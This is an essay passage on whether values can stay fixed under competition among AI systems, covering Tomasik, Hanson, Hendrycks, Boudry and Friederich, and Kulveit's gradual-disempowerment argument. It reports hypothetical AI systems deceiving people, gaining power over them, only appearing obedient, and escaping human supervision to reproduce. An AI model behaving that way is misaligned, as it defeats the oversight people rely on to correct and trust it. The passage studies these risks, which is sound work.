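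Tomasik quotes Yudkowsky's argument that an AI system that improves itself through a billion changes, with some independent chance of a mistake each time, is virtually certain to go wrong. To have a 90% chance of making no mistakes, it would have to keep the risk below about one in ten billion per change. Yudkowsky therefore wanted AI systems to prove that each change was safe. Tomasik doubts that systems that learn the way today's do will be able to provide such proofs.

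A dominant institution could avoid much of this by changing slowly and restoring earlier copies after mistakes. An AI developer in a close race might fall behind if it moved that slowly. The two sides therefore disagree more about whether anyone will be secure enough to take this approach than about whether it is technically possible.

Tomasik also thinks it would be a remarkable coincidence if, out of all the creatures in Earth's history, we were the ones whose values lasted. He compares people who expect compassion to keep growing to a small mammal 50 million years ago that notices tails getting longer and expects the trend to continue. This is a good reason to doubt trends but a weaker reason to doubt lock-in, because some generation has to be alive if lock-in happens, and the invention of machines that can copy minds would be evidence about which one. It is harder to answer his other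 point, that even if some civilisation eventually fixes its values, they may have drifted a long way from ours by then.

### Faithful copies still compete

Even perfect copying would remove only the transmission part of Price's equation, so selection would continue. Hanson, whom Tomasik quotes on this point, accepts that AI systems might store their values in small, protected modules, but he expects the overall mix of values to keep drifting as more competitive systems gain influence.

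Accurate copying would make weak selection more powerful, because no copying errors would cancel out a small growth advantage. Selection could also act much faster. A value that gives its holders a 2% growth advantage per generation would take 5,800 years to spread from 1% of a human population to half, but only about 19 years among machines that copy themselves once a month.

Error correction supports momentum only if something also limits competition. In *AGI and Lock-in*, a dominant institution does this. The paper also mentions that values might stabilise without one if AI systems with different aims were equally good at gathering resources, which is the assumption behind strategy-stealing.

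Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, expects selection among AI systems to be strong. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), he argues that they will meet Lewontin's conditions because developers build many variants, base new systems on old ones, and keep those that do best. Firms and armies that hand over more decisions to AI will tend to beat those that hold back. Hendrycks worries that this process will favour systems that look after their own interests, including by deceiving people and gaining power over them.

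The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich reply in *The Selfish Machine?* (2024) that this is more like domestication than natural selection in the wild. Dog breeders can choose to breed docile dogs. If AI developers and their customers want obedient systems, even fierce competition for customers could make AI more obedient. But Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that if AI systems escaped human supervision and reproduced by themselves, selection could make them very dangerous.

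Dogs are a helpful comparison, but breeders can usually tell whether a dog bites, while a buyer may be unable to tell an obedient system from one that only seems obedient. Such a buyer will reward both equally. This is the problem in Braganza's model of proxies, where competition favours whatever people measure. Domestication could also succeed without preserving the values that people have now. A firm might want software that obeys the firm, and an army might want weapons that obey its generals, regardless of what everyone else would have chosen.

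### Could people lose influence without a takeover?

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, describes how this could happen even if no AI system seized power. Economies, states and cultures have served human interests partly because they needed people. Employers needed workers, governments needed taxpayers and soldiers, and ideas needed people to spread them. If machines can fill these roles more cheaply, organisations that keep relying on people will be at a disadvantage, and those that survive will have less reason to care what people want. This argument resembles Garfinkel's worry about democracy but also covers the economy and culture.

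People could in theory resist through their votes and spending, but Kulveit and colleagues expect each kind of influence to weaken along with the others, since a rich industry can lobby the state and shape public opinion. Nobody has yet observed the whole process, so it is hard to say how strongly people would resist once they noticed it.

Christiano suggested in 2014 that people who own capital may not need to work to keep their influence, which could help their values last despite competition. If machines carry out their owners' wishes more faithfully than employees do, and most income comes from investments, someone with 1% of the world's wealth could expect to keep about 1% of it. Christiano considered this possible but not very likely.

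Tomasik replies that an expected share isn't a guaranteed one. People make different investments, and some do much better than others. Suppose the holders of a value own 10% of all wealth, and luck keeps moving their share up or down with no bias. If nothing limits these movements and nobody converts, they have a 10% chance of eventually owning almost everything and a 90% chance of eventually owning almost nothing. The original mix of values disappears in both cases, even though their expected share stays at 10% throughout.

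Politics also causes changes that aren't random. Governments confiscate fortunes, coalitions form against whoever is strongest, and wars destroy the property of people who live near one another and often share values. Christiano agreed that everyone else might join forces to eliminate a value held by 10% of people. His argument also leaves out people who own nothing. If the owners of capital kept their influence and everyone else lost theirs, the values that guide society would shift toward the owners' values, even if no owner's values changed.

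### The cost of stopping competition

The most reliable way to prevent these shifts is to give somebody enough power to stop them, which is itself dangerous. Assadi quotes Caplan's warning that a global totalitarian state could survive by avoiding all change, since it would have no rivals to fall behind. MacAskill adds that people who become dictators are more likely than others to be cruel. He also thinks they would rarely have to defend their moral views to anyone who disagreed. If they could design their subjects to be loyal, they wouldn't need to suppress dissent.

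Assadi therefore urges caution about promoting a world government and suggests that coordination among states may be more promising. He also questions how much anyone can do, because the more competition rather than deliberate choice has determined history, the more reason there is both to fear value erosion and to doubt that a deliberate effort could prevent it.

Lock-in needn't fix every value. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest that an institution could resist all sources of change except a few that people endorse, such as voting or moral reflection. It might permanently ban certain weapons, for instance, while leaving most other questions open. This would prevent competition from deciding those questions but allow conversion to continue. Voters could still adopt values the founders would have hated, and the founders would have to decide in advance whether to let that happen.
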